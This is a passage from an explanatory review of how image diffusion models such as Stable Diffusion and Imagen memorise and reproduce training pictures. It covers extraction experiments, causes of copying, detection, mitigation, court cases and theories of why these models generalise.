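For Imagen, the researchers prompted the model with only the 1,000 most duplicated captions and found 23 copies of training pictures. They then tried the captions of unusual training pictures, which they defined as those whose CLIP embeddings were furthest from their 1,000 nearest neighbours. They also trained 16 small models on random halves of CIFAR10, without captions, and generated about a million pictures with them.

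| Model | What the researchers tried | Training pictures recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated captions | 107 | 1 in 3,300 captions |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most unusual pictures | 0 | |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated captions | 23 | 1 in 43 captions |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual pictures | 3 | 1 in 167 pictures |
| CIFAR10 models | 1,048,576 samples without captions | 1,280 | 1 in 39 training pictures |

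### How often copying happens

The number of training pictures copied was 107, but the 175 million outputs include more copies than that. Each flagged caption produced between 10 and 500 copies, so the total is between 1,070 and 53,500, or between one output in 164,000 and one in 3,300.

Ordinary users should get copies less often than this, because few people type the exact caption of a heavily duplicated picture, but the experiment doesn't measure the difference. In a separate study, Gowthami Somepalli and others sampled Stable Diffusion without trying to provoke copies and still found some. As Nasr and colleagues point out, that study mainly compared the content and style of pictures rather than their pixels, so its results don't give a rate comparable to theirs.

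The true number of memorised pictures could also be much higher than 107, because the researchers tried only 0.2 per cent of the captions in the training set. A caption that produces a copy one time in a hundred would give about five copies in 500 runs, and would reach the required ten only about 3 per cent of the time. A picture that copies only part of a photograph would usually not meet the limit either.

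Generating a million samples from the CIFAR10 models recovered only 2.5 per cent of their training pictures. In another test on that dataset, the researchers guessed whether a picture had been in a model's training set from how well the model removed noise from it. They correctly identified 71 per cent of training pictures while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. The models' weights evidently depend in a detectable way on many more pictures than the models reproduce.

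Nasr and colleagues conclude that Imagen memorised more than Stable Diffusion, but their two rates for duplicated captions are not directly comparable. Imagen's 23 copies came from its 1,000 most duplicated captions, while Stable Diffusion's 107 came from a list 350 times as long, which included many captions that were duplicated less often. If all 107 had come from the first 1,000 captions on that list, Stable Diffusion's rate would have been 10.7 per cent, higher than Imagen's 2.3 per cent. The comparison of unusual pictures is better evidence that Imagen memorised more, because Imagen reproduced 3 out of 500 and Stable Diffusion reproduced none out of 10,000.

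### Duplicates, model size and captions

Most of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set. This is weak evidence that duplication causes copying, since the researchers had searched only among duplicated pictures. They also ran a more informative, controlled test on CIFAR10. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates from the 50,000 pictures, trained a new model and repeated the search. The number of recovered pictures fell by 23 per cent, from 1,280 to 986. Duplication therefore contributes to copying but isn't necessary for it, since the three unusual pictures that Imagen copied had no duplicates.

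Larger models and longer training also increase memorisation. Among CIFAR10 models of similar quality, at a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test for training pictures identified 17 per cent of them in a model with 25 million weights and 43 per cent in one with 130 million. The increase with size was uneven, and the test identified about as large a share in one model with 58 million weights as in some larger ones. As training went on and FID improved, the test went from identifying 7 per cent of training pictures to nearly all of them, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

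Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found the same dependence by comparing how well a model denoises training and held-out pictures. On both CIFAR and the much larger ImageNet, the gap grew with training time and model size and shrank with more training data. It was widest at medium noise levels. After enough training, the error began to rise on held-out pictures but kept falling on training pictures. The models they studied do not take written prompts, and such a gap can exist even if the model never outputs a copy of a training picture.

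These results also explain why the CIFAR10 rate is a poor guide to Stable Diffusion. The CIFAR10 models that Nasr and colleagues used to study model size had at least 500 weights for every picture in the dataset, compared with five or six for Stable Diffusion.

Captions matter because they narrow what the model is likely to draw. A hundred near-duplicates among 160 million pictures are fewer than one in a million, so a model sampled without a prompt would hardly ever produce that picture. But if the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz" appears with only one portrait, the model has learned what to draw for it from that portrait alone. A later study by Somepalli and others found that highly specific captions are a major cause of copying, and proposed training with several captions for each picture.

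### From the caption to the copy

Given pure noise and no prompt, the best possible denoiser predicts a blur, roughly the mean of the whole training set. Given a prompt, it predicts the mean of the training pictures paired with that prompt. If there is only one such picture, the denoiser can return it in the first step.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, proved a version of this and followed the consequences through the remaining steps. They showed that if the training loss for a picture and its caption is low enough, the first estimate with the prompt is close to the picture with high probability. Guidance then exaggerates it. At each step the computer runs the denoiser once with the prompt and once without, and extrapolates from the difference:

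$$\hat{x}_g = \hat{x}_{\varnothing} + g\,(\hat{x}_c - \hat{x}_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\hat{x}_c$ is the estimate with the prompt, $\hat{x}_{\varnothing}$ is the estimate without it, and $g$ is the guidance strength. At the first step, $\hat{x}_{\varnothing}$ is close to the training mean $\mu$ and $\hat{x}_c$ is close to the memorised picture $x^*$, so the guided estimate is about $\mu + g(x^*-\mu)$. Suppose a value is 0.5 on average over the training set and 0.6 in the memorised picture. With a guidance strength of 7, the estimate is 1.2, twice the value in the memorised picture.

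The overshoot affects the later steps because the computer moves the noisy image towards this exaggerated estimate. At the next step both runs of the denoiser start from an image that already carries a strong trace of the training picture. The run without the prompt therefore starts to drift towards that picture too. At the last step the error of the final image is

$$x_0 - x^* = (\hat{x}_c - x^*) + (g-1)(\hat{x}_c - \hat{x}_{\varnothing})$$

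The final image is guaranteed to be an accurate copy if both estimates have reached the memorised picture. Agreement between the estimates is not enough, because they could agree on some other picture. These proofs assume that both estimates are exact means, which a real network only approximates.

This account fits the usual way of detecting memorised prompts, which Yuxin Wen and others introduced in 2024. They found that the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt is unusually large for memorised prompts. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, showed that the size of this difference works well at high noise levels but separates memorised from ordinary prompts poorly at low ones. At low noise, the direction of the difference is more informative, because for memorised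 prompts it is close to the direction of the score computed without the prompt. Their detector combines size and direction, and needs only two runs of the denoiser with the prompt and two without, so it can flag a prompt before the model generates a picture.

### The role of the text encoder

Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace much of the copying to how Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads short prompts. The text encoder, CLIP, always receives 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the software fills the unused places after a shorter prompt by repeating the marker for the end of the text. CLIP's training matches only the end marker's embedding to the picture, so this embedding comes to summarise the whole prompt. The padding tokens have nearly the same embedding, so with a short prompt the denoiser receives dozens of near-copies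 of the summary.

To test which embeddings matter, Kim and No collected 458 prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 reliably returns a training picture. They blanked different parts of the embedding and compared the result with the original output using SSCD, a similarity score designed to detect copied pictures. A score of 1 means the two pictures are the same, and they treat anything above 0.5 as a copy.

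| Embeddings blanked | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| End marker | 0.95 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| Padding | 0.07 |
| End marker and padding | 0.04 |

The words matter a little, since blanking them lowered the score to just under Kim and No's threshold, but the padding matters far more. When Kim and No replaced the padding with exclamation marks, similarity fell to 0.14, and the model again drew different pictures from different starting noise. They also note that all previously reported memorised prompts have fewer than 40 tokens, but this is weak evidence, because short captions are common on the web.

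They use the same mechanism to explain why exact copies are much rarer in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder, OpenCLIP, and no longer pads with the end marker. Others have credited the removal of duplicates from its training data. The two versions differ in both text encoding and training data, so comparing them cannot show which change reduced the copying. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which also has the newer text encoder, still copies some pictures, so the repeated end marker can't be the only cause.

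### Whether a few neurons hold the pictures

Two research groups reported in 2024 that they could stop Stable Diffusion from copying training images by removing a small part of the network. One method, NeMo, removes neurons that respond unusually strongly to memorised prompts. The other adapts Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models, and removes 1 per cent of the weights in certain layers. This suggested that memorised pictures are stored in identifiable parts of the network.

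In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf (who had been the lead developer of NeMo) and colleagues (2026) tested whether pruning had really removed memorised pictures from the model. They took pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is known to copy and counted a picture as memorised if at least one of ten outputs was a copy, meaning that its SSCD score was above 0.7. The original model copied 98 per cent of the pictures, compared with 20 per cent after pruning with NeMo and none after pruning with Wanda. The team then searched for text embeddings that would bring the pictures back, adjusting each caption's embedding in 50 small steps so that the pruned model denoised the training picture better. With the new embeddings, the NeMo model copied 99 per cent of the pictures and the Wanda model 72 per cent.

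This search uses the training picture, so it breaks the rule that Nasr and colleagues set for extraction. An embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 59,000 numbers, which might be enough to describe a picture in detail, so the search could in principle have stored the picture in the embedding. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this by running the same search on pictures that the model had not memorised. Fifty steps reproduced almost none of them, and reliably reproducing an arbitrary picture took more than 500 steps. The pruned models must therefore still have held a good deal of information about the memorised pictures.

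The evidence on location also goes against the idea that a few neurons store a memorised picture. For one such picture, the researchers started the search from 100 random embeddings. All 100 searches led to the same picture, but the final embeddings were more spread out than the random ones. The network activity they caused differed about as much as it does between prompts for different pictures. NeMo and Wanda also picked out weights in different layers.

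These findings are compatible with Kim and No's experiments, but they limit the conclusions we can draw from them. Kim and No explain how an ordinary caption retrieves a stored picture. Changing the padding blocks that route, but the picture can remain in the weights and be retrieved another way. Repeated end markers are also not necessary for copying, since embeddings that began as random numbers produced copies too. The disagreement with the 2024 pruning studies is more direct, because both sides make claims about where the same pictures are stored. The later experiments are more convincing because they tested the pruned models with many embeddings instead of only the original captions.

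### Copies of part of a picture

All these experiments focus on near-exact copies, but Stable Diffusion also reproduces parts of pictures, which researchers call template memorisation. The model might copy the background and an object's pose while changing the object's colour or pattern. Ryan Webster documented many such cases in 2023 when he published 500 candidate prompts for memorisation, which most later studies use. Kim and No count only 86 of the 500 as returning a nearly identical training picture whatever the starting noise.

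Templates could arise from the denoiser's averaging. Suppose a shop uses one photograph of a T-shirt for a thousand designs and changes only the print. The mean of these pictures is sharp everywhere except on the print. The model would then learn the folds and the background exactly but generate a new design each time.

Measures of copying handle template copies badly. A large area with a new pattern pushes the pixel distance above 0.15, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found that scores based on SSCD also failed to capture these copies properly. Kim and No left templates out of their main analysis, so it is uncertain whether the padding plays the same part in copied layouts as in copied photographs.

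### How well countermeasures work

Removing near-duplicates before training is the simplest precaution, but in the CIFAR10 test it prevented less than a quarter of the copies. Nasr and colleagues expected it to work better for large models such as Stable Diffusion, where the recovered pictures had far more duplicates, but they did not retrain one to test this. They also tried differentially private training, which limits how much any single picture can affect the weights and adds noise to the updates. With their code, training on CIFAR10 failed every time, even with very weak privacy settings.

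Other methods change how a trained model samples. They may add random words to the prompt, adjust its embedding, delay guidance or choose different starting noise. A model can avoid copying by ignoring the prompt, so a useful method must also keep the picture faithful to it. *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) changes the attention weights, which control how strongly each token affects the picture. The method spreads attention more evenly across neighbouring tokens in the first few steps. Throughout sampling, it also doubles the weight of the prompt's words and cuts the weight of the padding to a tenth.

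They tested it on 500 memorised prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0. On version 1.4, its outputs matched the prompts slightly better than those of a method that adjusts the starting noise (CLIP scores of 0.273 and 0.265) when both were equally similar to the training pictures. Doubling the weight of the words did not bring the copies back, which agrees with Kim and No's finding that the words matter less than the padding. The same settings also reduced template copying in DeepFloyd IF, which uses a different text encoder.

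These sampling methods don't change the weights, so they can protect a service that runs the model on its own computers, but anyone who downloads the model can switch them off. Kowalczuk and colleagues instead briefly retrained all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove the memorised pictures. They repeatedly searched for embeddings that triggered a copy and trained the model to generate similar pictures from them that were not copies. A new search then recovered only 2 per cent of the memorised pictures, and FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. The method requires a list of the memorised pictures, so it cannot remove ones that nobody has found.

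Much less is known about how often newer models copy. Kim and No wrote that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, both from 2024. Kowalczuk and colleagues call Stable Diffusion 1.4 the only model with a comprehensive public set of memorised prompts. They expect less copying in recent models because developers now select their data more carefully and remove more duplicates. But recent models are also much larger, which by itself would increase memorisation.

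Repeating the original search on a newer model would be harder, even for someone who had the captions, because the search relies on different starting noise giving different pictures. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that many newer models produce much the same composition each time for a short prompt, so ten similar outputs might only show a lack of variety rather than memorization. Researchers would need the training pictures to tell which it was.

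### Whether the model contains the pictures

Courts have begun to consider whether a model is itself a copy of the pictures it can reproduce. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. Getty then took its claim to the Court of Appeal, according to *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In November 2025, a Munich court reached the opposite conclusion about song lyrics in ChatGPT.

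Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, write that US courts have not yet faced the question of when a model contains a copy of a work. They think that under current law, judges will most likely find that a language model contains a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they consider this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has previously represented defendants in generative AI copyright cases, including the artists' lawsuit against Stability AI.

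If courts applied the same test to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the 107 recovered pictures would probably count as copies, because their captions are enough to retrieve them. Most of the other 160 million would not. A pruned model would be a harder case, because someone with the weights and the original photograph can still recover the copy even though the caption no longer retrieves it.

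## Two models trained on different photographs

Nasr and colleagues searched 175 million images generated by Stable Diffusion and found copies of 107 training pictures. A network that fully minimized the training loss would produce only copies, so networks can generate new images only because they fall short of that minimum. Several groups have studied how they fall short, using models small enough to train many times.

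### Why a perfect denoiser can only copy

For a training set of $N$ pictures $x^1, \dots, x^N$, the weighted mean that the best possible denoiser returns has an exact formula. Because the noise is Gaussian, the weight of each training picture depends on the square of its distance from the noisy picture, and the mean works out as

$$\hat{x}(x_t)=\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x^i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x^i\rVert^2/2(1-a_t)\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\lVert x_t-\sqrt{a_t}\,x^j\rVert^2/2(1-a_t)\right)}$$

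To apply this formula, a computer would scale every training picture by $\sqrt{a_t}$, as the noising step does, measure how far each one is from the noisy picture, and turn the distances into weights that add up to one.

Suppose the training set consists of two one-pixel pictures, with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and the noisy pixel has the value 0.6.

| $a_t$ | Standard deviation of the noise | Weight of the dark picture | Weight of the light picture | Estimate |
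|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.80 |

At the higher noise level, the noise is wider than the gap between the two pictures, so the estimate is a mid-grey between them. At the lower noise level, the noisy pixel is two standard deviations from the shrunken light picture and four from the dark one, so nearly all the weight goes to the light picture and the estimate is essentially that training picture.

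Each sampling step brings the noisy image closer to the favoured picture, which raises that picture's weight at the next step. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2025) attributes the copying to this feedback loop. Every run ends on 0.2 or 0.8. A grey of 0.5 would be a reasonable third picture, but a run could end there only if it started exactly on the dividing line between the other two.

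With real pictures, the formula settles on one training picture much sooner, while the image is still very noisy, because the distance adds up over all the pixels. Suppose the training set has two plain pictures the size of a CIFAR10 picture (3,072 values each), a dark one with every value at 0.2 and a light one with every value at 0.8. If the computer adds noise to the light one until $a_t$ is 0.5, the dark one has a weight of about $10^{-240}$.

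Adding photographs does little to stop the formula from copying. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that the number of training pictures would have to grow exponentially with the number of values in a picture. No collection is nearly that large.

### Same noise, different photographs

If real networks followed the formula, two models trained on entirely different photographs could not generate the same picture. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, using CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. They shrank the portraits to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates and selected pairs of subsets with no picture in common, ranging in size from one picture to 100,000. They trained a separate denoiser on each subset, a U-Net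 (a convolutional network that processes a picture at several scales) with 7.6 million weights. They then started both denoisers in each pair from the same noise.

With up to 100 training pictures, each network produced near-copies of pictures in its own subset, so the two outputs differed. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training picture but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the closest picture in either subset.

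A network trained on a single portrait denoised that portrait very well and every other portrait badly. As the training set grew, the error rose on training pictures and fell on new ones. With 100,000 training pictures, the two errors matched at every noise level.

A repeat of the comparison used photographs of bedrooms. Networks trained on 100 bedrooms combined patches of several pictures instead of copying whole ones. A smaller network without the U-Net's multiple scales also converged when each subset had 20,000 bedroom photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. The agreement was not perfect. One pair of face models generated different faces from the same noise, diverging about halfway through sampling.

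The two networks shared an architecture, a training recipe and a starting point. Their photographs came from the same collection, but no photograph was used to train both. With 100 training photographs, a network's output visibly depended on which ones it had trained on. With 100,000, that dependence had almost vanished, so the networks must have learned something the two subsets had in common. Dependence on the particular training sample is called variance. Measuring it by comparing two models is a stricter test than comparing average error on training and held-out photographs, because it checks individual outputs.

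Low variance doesn't mean that the learned distribution is the right one. If a large set of points along a curve is split into two random halves and a straight line is fitted to each, the two lines will nearly coincide, but neither will follow the curve. This shared error is called bias, and two networks of the same design could have one too. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as variance close to zero, whatever the bias, and warn that good-looking samples don't guarantee low bias.

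For photographs nobody knows the ideal denoiser, so they measured bias on artificial pictures for which theory gives the best possible result:

- On pictures of smooth regions separated by smooth contours, the networks came close to the optimum.
- On pictures of a single disc, which could vary only in position, size and two brightness values, the ideal denoiser would keep just those variations. The network also let through some noise in the form of ripples along the disc's edge and across the background.
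- On portraits whose pixels the researchers had shuffled, always in the same way, the network did much worse than on ordinary portraits. The ideal denoiser would do equally well on both, since it could undo the shuffle, denoise and shuffle again.

The networks therefore have a built-in bias toward patterns that follow contours and vary smoothly between them. This bias suits photographs, which probably explains how 100,000 portraits could be enough. It also means that part of the similarity between the two networks came from their shared design.

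The experiment also concerns only how the networks' output differs from their training data, since both halves of CelebA show celebrities and not a sample of the world's faces. Even for that comparison, it can't rule out that both networks generate some kind of face less often than it appears in the data.

### A mosaic of patches

Kamb and Ganguli asked which pictures a network would produce if it minimized its training loss as well as its architecture allows. They studied convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. Such a network estimates each pixel using only the window around it, and it does the same computation at every position.

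They worked out the best denoiser under these two restrictions. For the pixel at position $p$, its estimate is

$$\hat{x}(p)=\sum_{q} w_q(p)\,q_0$$

where $q$ runs over every patch, from any position in any training picture, that is the same size as the window, and $q_0$ is the value of the patch's central pixel. The weight $w_q(p)$ follows the same rule as in the copying formula, but the distance is between the patch and the noisy window around $p$. Each pixel therefore has its own set of weights. The feedback loop still pulls every window towards one training patch, but distant windows can end up on patches from different pictures.

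In the paper's simplest example, the training set has two pictures, one all black and one all white. The copying formula can output only those two. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the patch formula can output any pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the window around it. Stripes two pixels wide meet this condition, but a lone black pixel on white does not. The number of such patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture. Kamb and Ganguli call these outputs locally consistent patch mosaics.

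A convolutional network can partly tell positions apart, because its software usually fills the area beyond the picture's edge with zeros. Kamb and Ganguli therefore had their formula match patches at an edge or corner only with training patches from the same kind of place. They also measured the window size their trained networks used, which was large at high noise levels and shrank to 3 by 3 pixels by the end. They gave the formula the same sizes because they had no theory to predict them, so the formula is not completely independent of the networks it describes.

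They then ran the formula and the trained networks from the same starting noise, 100 times for each setting, and compared the two pictures pixel by pixel using $r^2$, where 1 is perfect agreement. They tested two convolutional designs, the U-Net and a plainer ResNet, on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller from CIFAR10, CelebA, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (grey pictures of clothes).

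| Network and dataset | Median $r^2$, mosaic formula | Median $r^2$, copying formula |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| ResNet, FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| ResNet, CIFAR10 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, CelebA | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| U-Net, FashionMNIST | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| U-Net, CelebA | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| U-Net with attention, CIFAR10 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

These figures come from the full results. One passage of the main text gives 0.90 for the ResNet on both CIFAR10 and FashionMNIST. The last column is needed to interpret the others, because even a formula that only copies training pictures reaches 0.80 against a U-Net on FashionMNIST, where small grey shirts look much alike. The evidence for the mosaic is strongest on CIFAR10 and CelebA, where the copying formula does badly.

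The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on FashionMNIST sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes, and the formula often drew the same faulty garment from the same noise. Late in sampling, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so the computation for one part of a garment cannot account for how many legs have already formed elsewhere. This may also be why larger models draw people with too many fingers or limbs, but those models have attention layers, which the FashionMNIST networks lacked.

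An attention layer can use every part of a picture when computing any one part, which breaks the assumption of small windows. Kamb and Ganguli compared the unmodified formula with an existing U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR10. Agreement fell to 0.77, though it was better than the copying formula's in 95 per cent of cases. Some outputs were as incoherent as the mosaic and closely resembled it, and others were coherent but looked nothing like it. In the largest group, the network drew a recognisable object that followed the mosaic's shapes and colours, often with a smoother background. Attention seemed to turn the mosaic into an object, but the theory doesn't explain how.

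*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* independently uses the same idea, combining denoisers for small regions into one that closely resembles a trained network. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, look for a simpler description, because the patch formula needs a sum over every patch in the training set. They use methods from physics to predict how quickly distant pixels become related early in sampling. Their prediction held on a grid of black and white cells and on MNIST.

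### Whether the small windows come from the network or from the pictures

Kamb and Ganguli attribute the small windows to convolution. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute them to the training photographs. Their main evidence is the Wiener filter, the best denoiser that can only take weighted sums of pixel values. It has no convolutions, but it relies on nearby pixels much as trained networks do.

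The Wiener filter uses the principal components of the data, which are patterns of pixels that vary together, such as the whole picture being lighter or its left side being darker. If a pattern has variance $\lambda$ across the training pictures, the filter keeps this fraction of it:

$$\frac{a_t\lambda}{a_t\lambda+1-a_t}$$

At $a_t=0.5$, a pattern with a variance of 9 keeps 90 per cent of its strength, while one with a variance of 1/9 keeps 10 per cent. In ordinary photographs, the patterns with high variance are broad and smooth because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so the estimate for a pixel depends mostly on the pixels around it. As the noise falls, finer patterns survive and the estimate depends increasingly on the pixel itself. This would explain the shrinking windows that Kamb and Ganguli had to measure.

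If the data determine the windows, different photographs should produce different windows, and Lukoianov and colleagues found that they do. On CIFAR10, where objects can appear anywhere, a network's estimate for a pixel depended on a simple patch around it. On centred portraits, the estimate for a pixel in one eye also depended on the other eye. Networks of different designs showed similar patterns when trained on the same pictures. The researchers used these patterns to build a denoising formula that needs no training, and it matched a trained network better than earlier formulas of this kind.

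The experiment with shuffled portraits shows that the data can't explain everything. Shuffling moves related pixels far apart but leaves all the correlations in place, so a network that simply adopted the correlations in its data would have handled the shuffled portraits, but the U-Net did not. Kamb and Ganguli's own results on CelebA suggest that both the data and the architecture matter. Their U-Net, which can use the whole picture, agreed better with a version of the formula in which each window draws only on training patches from the same position ($r^2$ of 0.90 instead of 0.85). That makes sense for portraits, where the eyes are always in the same place. Their ResNet, which is limited to windows of 17 by 17 pixels, drew less structured faces and agreed better with the formula that mixes positions. The data seem to determine which pixels are worth using, and the architecture limits how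 well a network can use them.

### Stopping before the copies appear

Bonnaire and colleagues studied how training time affects copying. They shrank CelebA portraits to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images, trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 of them, and tested 10,000 samples at intervals during training. They counted a sample as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

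In a U-Net with 4 million weights, FID reached its best value after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training pictures. The network began copying those pictures later, after about 300 steps per picture. At that rate, copying would start after about 300,000 steps with 1,000 portraits and after about three million with 10,000. Between the best FID and the start of copying, the network makes good pictures that are not copies, and this period gets longer as the training set grows. With fewer than about 330 portraits, copying would begin before the pictures are good.

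A larger training set delays copying even when the network sees each picture just as often. Bonnaire and colleagues used the entire training set at every step, so after the same number of steps every network had seen each of its pictures equally often. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the size of the set.

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the delay by the shape of the score the network has to learn. The score has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for any large sample of portraits, and a jagged part, which shows up at low noise and depends on exactly which portraits are in the set. Neural networks usually learn smooth functions first, so they learn what the portraits have in common long before the details of each one. Bonnaire and colleagues also derived the same two stages mathematically for a simplified network with random, fixed first-layer weights,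 trained on Gaussian data.

Wider networks produced both good pictures and copies sooner, so the number of portraits needed to separate the two stages hardly changed between 1 and 16 million weights. With enough pictures, a network of a given size should never copy, however long it trains, because it can't represent the jagged function that copying requires. Most of these experiments used plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimiser common in practice. On artificial data, Adam produced the same two stages in far fewer steps, so the figure of 300 steps per picture doesn't carry over to other models.

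### Room to store the pictures

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) study the role of model size in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*. They hypothesise that a model of a given size learns to copy its training data when copying gives a lower loss than generalising. To test this, they needed data whose true distribution they knew, so they drew $N$ artificial training points from a small number of Gaussian clusters. Their models are also sets of clusters. A model with as many clusters as the true distribution can learn that distribution, while one with a cluster for every training point can store all the points.

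They compared two denoisers. One uses the true distribution, so it does fairly well on every training point but can't predict the random detail of any. The other stores $M$ of the training points exactly and fails on the rest. Its loss falls as $M$ grows, and at a single noise level the two losses are equal when

$$\frac{M}{N}\approx 1-\frac{1}{C\left(\psi\sigma^2+1\right)},\qquad \psi=\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}$$

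Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance within a cluster and $C$ is a constant between 1 and 2. For example, with $\sigma^2=1$, $C=1$ and $a_t=0.8$, storing points becomes the better strategy once the model can hold four fifths of them.

Training averages over many noise levels, which the calculation has to weight. Buchanan and colleagues chose the weights that best fitted the sizes at which their trained models began to copy. This switch from generalising to copying happened at about $4N/5$ clusters for every number of training points, dimension and number of true clusters they tried, including settings they had kept out of the fit. Because the weights were fitted, a match at any one setting proves little, but their success across all the settings is better evidence. In a second experiment, with synthetic pictures made by colouring FashionMNIST shapes, the models also began to copy as their size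 increased.

### Which experiments separate the accounts

| Account | Why outputs are not copies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli | The network sees small windows and treats positions alike | Each output matches a mosaic of training patches |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | Correlations between pixels make distant pixels uninformative | Different designs use the same windows on the same data, and new data change the windows |
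| Bonnaire and colleagues | Training stops before the network learns the details of single pictures | The same network copies if it trains longer, later with more pictures |
| Buchanan and colleagues | The model is too small for copying to give the lower loss | Copying sets in at a size proportional to the number of training examples |

Convolution can't fully explain why models don't copy, because convolutional networks can copy. The U-Net that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained on 80 by 80 portraits could draw on a window of 92 by 92 pixels, which covers the whole picture. The same architecture copied when trained on 100 portraits but not when trained on 100,000. Bonnaire and colleagues made the same network copy by changing only how long it trained. A U-Net's use of small windows therefore depends on how long it trains and on how many pictures, whereas the ResNet's small windows are built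 into its architecture.

Kamb and Ganguli suggest a reason for the windows that fits this. At low noise, an ideal denoiser has to distinguish every training picture. If it treats positions alike, it also has to distinguish each picture's shifted versions, of which there are 1,024 for a 32-by-32-pixel picture. Small patches have far fewer distinct forms, so a network may use the widest window for which its weights can represent the answer. If this conjecture is right, limited capacity causes the small windows, which produce the mosaic.

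The effects of training time and capacity are harder to separate. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained their networks for 1,000 passes through the data, and Kamb and Ganguli trained theirs for 300. Neither result shows what the networks would have done after ten times as many. If Bonnaire and colleagues are right, two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 portraits might agree at first and still begin to copy their training images later, unless they are too small to do so. Training such a pair for much longer would show whether this happens in networks of that size.

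The larger models that Kaiser and Kollmann studied also showed more signs of memorisation the longer they trained, which favours a role for time.

The mosaic account has an advantage over the others because it predicts individual pictures. The formulas for training time and capacity predict when copying starts, but not what a network draws before then.

### From small portraits to prompted models

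Nearly all of this evidence comes from pictures of 80 by 80 pixels or smaller and from networks that take at most a category label, not a written prompt. The networks have between about 1 million and 16 million weights, compared with Stable Diffusion's 890 million. Kamb and Ganguli say that their theory covers only convolutional networks without attention, and that more complex datasets need models that use attention and work on compressed pictures. Stable Diffusion is a model of this kind.

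Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on portraits of four sizes, enlarging the network along with the picture. They found that larger pictures need more training examples, but not in proportion to their size. Going from 80 by 80 pixels to 160 by 160 took far fewer additional examples than going from 40 by 40 to 80 by 80. They suggest that fine detail takes less data to learn once the coarse layout is fixed.

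The ratio of weights to training pictures also favours generalisation. The U-Net trained on 100,000 portraits had 76 weights per picture, and Stable Diffusion has five or six. By the reasoning of Buchanan and colleagues, a model that small for its data should be far from the point at which storing the training set becomes advantageous. But their calculation, like the experiments with faces, treats the training pictures as distinct. Web collections contain duplicates, which Kadkhodaie and colleagues removed from their data. In the copying formula, a picture that occurs a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as one that occurs once.

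Captions make a bigger difference, because they narrow the set of pictures that the ideal denoiser averages over. Millions of pictures may fit "a portrait of a woman", so a model could plausibly learn a distribution that doesn't depend on any single one. With the caption of the Ann Graham Lotz portrait, the model is in the same position as the U-Net that trained on a single face. A large model can therefore generalise for common captions and copy for rare ones, so no single number of training pictures marks the transition from copying to generalising. The transition depends on the number of different pictures for each kind of caption. Nobody has repeated the two-subset experiment on captioned web pictures at the scale of Stable Diffusion to find out how large that number has to be.

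## Leaving one artist out of the training set

When two models trained on separate sets of portraits draw nearly the same face, that face can hardly depend on any single portrait. Dai and Gifford measured this dependence directly by generating a picture, removing one part of the training data, and generating the picture again from the same starting noise to see whether it changed. The part they removed, which they call a unit, was a single picture, every picture of one person, or every work by one artist.

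The test follows the philosopher David Lewis's idea that, roughly, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. An artist's work did not cause a picture if a model trained without that work produces the same picture. If this is true of each unit in the training set, Dai and Gifford call the picture unattributable.

### Switching off the models that saw a unit

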